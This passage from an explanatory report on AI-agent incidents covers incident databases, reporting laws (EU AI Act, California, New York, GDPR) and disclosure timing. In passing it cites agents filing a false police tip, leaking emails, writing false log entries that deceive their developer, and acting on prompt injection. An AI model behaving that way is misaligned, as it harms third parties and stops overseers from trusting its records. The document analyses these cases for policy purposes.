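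Relying on published reports helps keep rumours out of an incident database, but it also leaves out facts that nobody has published. A journalist who writes about an agent's false tip to the police will ask what the tip said and how the police reacted. Few readers want to know the agent's system prompt, and the company may refuse to provide it. The database then records only what the article contains. Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026), a dashboard that updates automatically, has fields for the company, the agent, the technique and how the agent got in. These fields are useful for spotting trends, but another operator couldn't use them to check whether her own configuration has the same fault.

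The lists also draw on one another. PointGuard AI (2026) names the AI Incident Database among the sources for its tracker, so agreement between the two may come from a single article. Readers should check the totals as well. PointGuard's announcement, published on 18 February 2026, describes nearly 80 incidents across 2025 and 2026 and places more than half of them in "the first 90 days of 2026", although only 49 days of the year had passed.

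Even carefully kept incident lists can disagree, because there is no settled definition of a single incident. The 20 visa applications could be one entry or 20. The Hugging Face attack usually counts as one incident, although it involved about 700 agents. A rise in entries may therefore reflect more harm, more reporting or a different way of counting, and the lists don't show which.

Jack Nelson, head of information security at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that the CVE system would be a reasonable model. A CVE is a numbered public record of a security flaw, so everyone can refer to the flaw by the same name. He admits the match isn't exact. A software flaw is the same in every copy of the program, whereas an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, memory and tools. A CVE for agents would have to include those details, which are the ones companies most often leave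 out.

### Who has to report

Laws written for AI mainly cover disasters. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but an agent that manages somebody's email usually isn't one.

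California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, while a model deceiving its developer counts if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The false log entries in the Hugging Face case perhaps come closest to meeting the deception criterion, but the law almost certainly doesn't cover the Medicare breach or the Philadelphia tip. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, starting in January 2027.

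Data protection law is more likely to apply to the ordinary failures of persistent agents. Under the GDPR, whoever is responsible for personal data must report a breach to the authorities within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, they must also tell the people affected. Every US state has its own breach law, usually limited to sensitive details such as Social Security numbers.

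On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force announced a broader demand that AI companies notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) connects the change to Anthropic's disclosures. The demand is the only one of these American rules that would clearly have covered the Philadelphia tip. It isn't clear what law it rests on, how quickly a company must act or what happens if it doesn't.

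NIST (the US standards agency) and two security agencies followed with guidance in mid-October, but it is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The Mitiga executive objects that it offers little to the organisations those agents break into. The guidance also excludes actions caused by prompt injection from its definition of a control incident because it treats them as instructed, a distinction that would matter little to the owner of an affected website.

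An individual who runs an agent as a hobby has almost none of these duties. She isn't developing a frontier model, and the AI Act's rules for users exclude purely personal activity. If her agent publishes a false accusation, she may be liable for defamation, but she doesn't have to report the incident. The GDPR is the main exception. It also exempts purely personal activity, but EU courts don't apply this exemption to putting other people's data on the open internet. The researcher in the running example also uses her agent for work. If it leaked her correspondents' emails, as Ash did, she could have 72 hours to report the leak and might well not know about the deadline.

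### How quickly to tell people

Waiting to report an incident can be reasonable, because early facts are often wrong and publishing a weakness before anyone has fixed it could help attackers. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer at the identity company Trulioo, calls 70 days far too long but accepts that a company needs some time to repair vulnerabilities and confirm the facts.

The security risk applies mainly to publication. Privately telling Services Australia about the vulnerability in its portal would have helped the agency fix it without alerting attackers. A company can therefore notify the affected party at once and publish later. Publication should still have a deadline, because other organisations may have the same vulnerability, and a company that can wait for a convenient time may never publish.

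Incomplete facts are a better reason for caution, but they justify only a short delay. If a company sent a warning for each of the 30,000 false alarms in the earlier example, recipients would soon ignore its emails, including the few that mattered. It should wait until a person has read the transcript and concluded that the agent probably did something to somebody else's system. This review takes hours rather than weeks. The first notice can say what remains uncertain, and a later one can correct it.

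Waiting can also leave the facts less complete, because the affected party may lose its own records. By the time the email about Medicare arrived, a website that deletes its logs after 30 days would have had none left to check OpenAI's account of what the agent had read. The Mitiga executive cites these delays in advising organisations to keep their logs for longer, but a small website may not have the money or staff to do so. It would not need to if the operator sent the times and addresses on the first day.
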